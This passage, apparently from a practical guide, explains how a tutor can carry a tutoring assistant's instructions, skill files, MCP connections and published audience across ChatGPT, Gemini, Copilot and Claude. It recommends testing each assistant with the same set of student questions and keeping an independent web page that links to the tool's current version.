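> Ask what the student has tried. Give one hint at a time. Compare the student's answer with the worked solution in problems.pdf, but never quote the solution.

The tutor could use this text in Gemini, Copilot or Claude with few changes. If an assistant doesn't accept skill files, the tutor can paste in the instructions and upload the PDF separately. Instructions that mention a particular product's features, such as ChatGPT's image generator, need rewriting.

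The same instructions may not produce the same tutoring in every assistant. One model may keep giving one hint at a time, while another solves the whole problem after the student asks twice. The assistants may also differ in how readily they load the skill, so a description that works well in ChatGPT may need to be more specific elsewhere. The tutor should test each product with the same set of student questions before recommending it to a class.

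Connections are harder to move than text. An MCP server built for a plugin may work with other assistants that support MCP, but each assistant needs its own setup and login. OpenAI's listing and review details are specific to its directory, so developers would have to prepare them again for another one.

A GPT's audience doesn't transfer to another company's assistant, because the GPT's links and store ratings belong to ChatGPT and the new assistant can't redirect the people who used them. Anyone who plans to keep publishing would benefit from having their own web page that describes the tool and links to its current version. A tutor, for example, can give students that page's address and change the link on it the next time a platform retires something.
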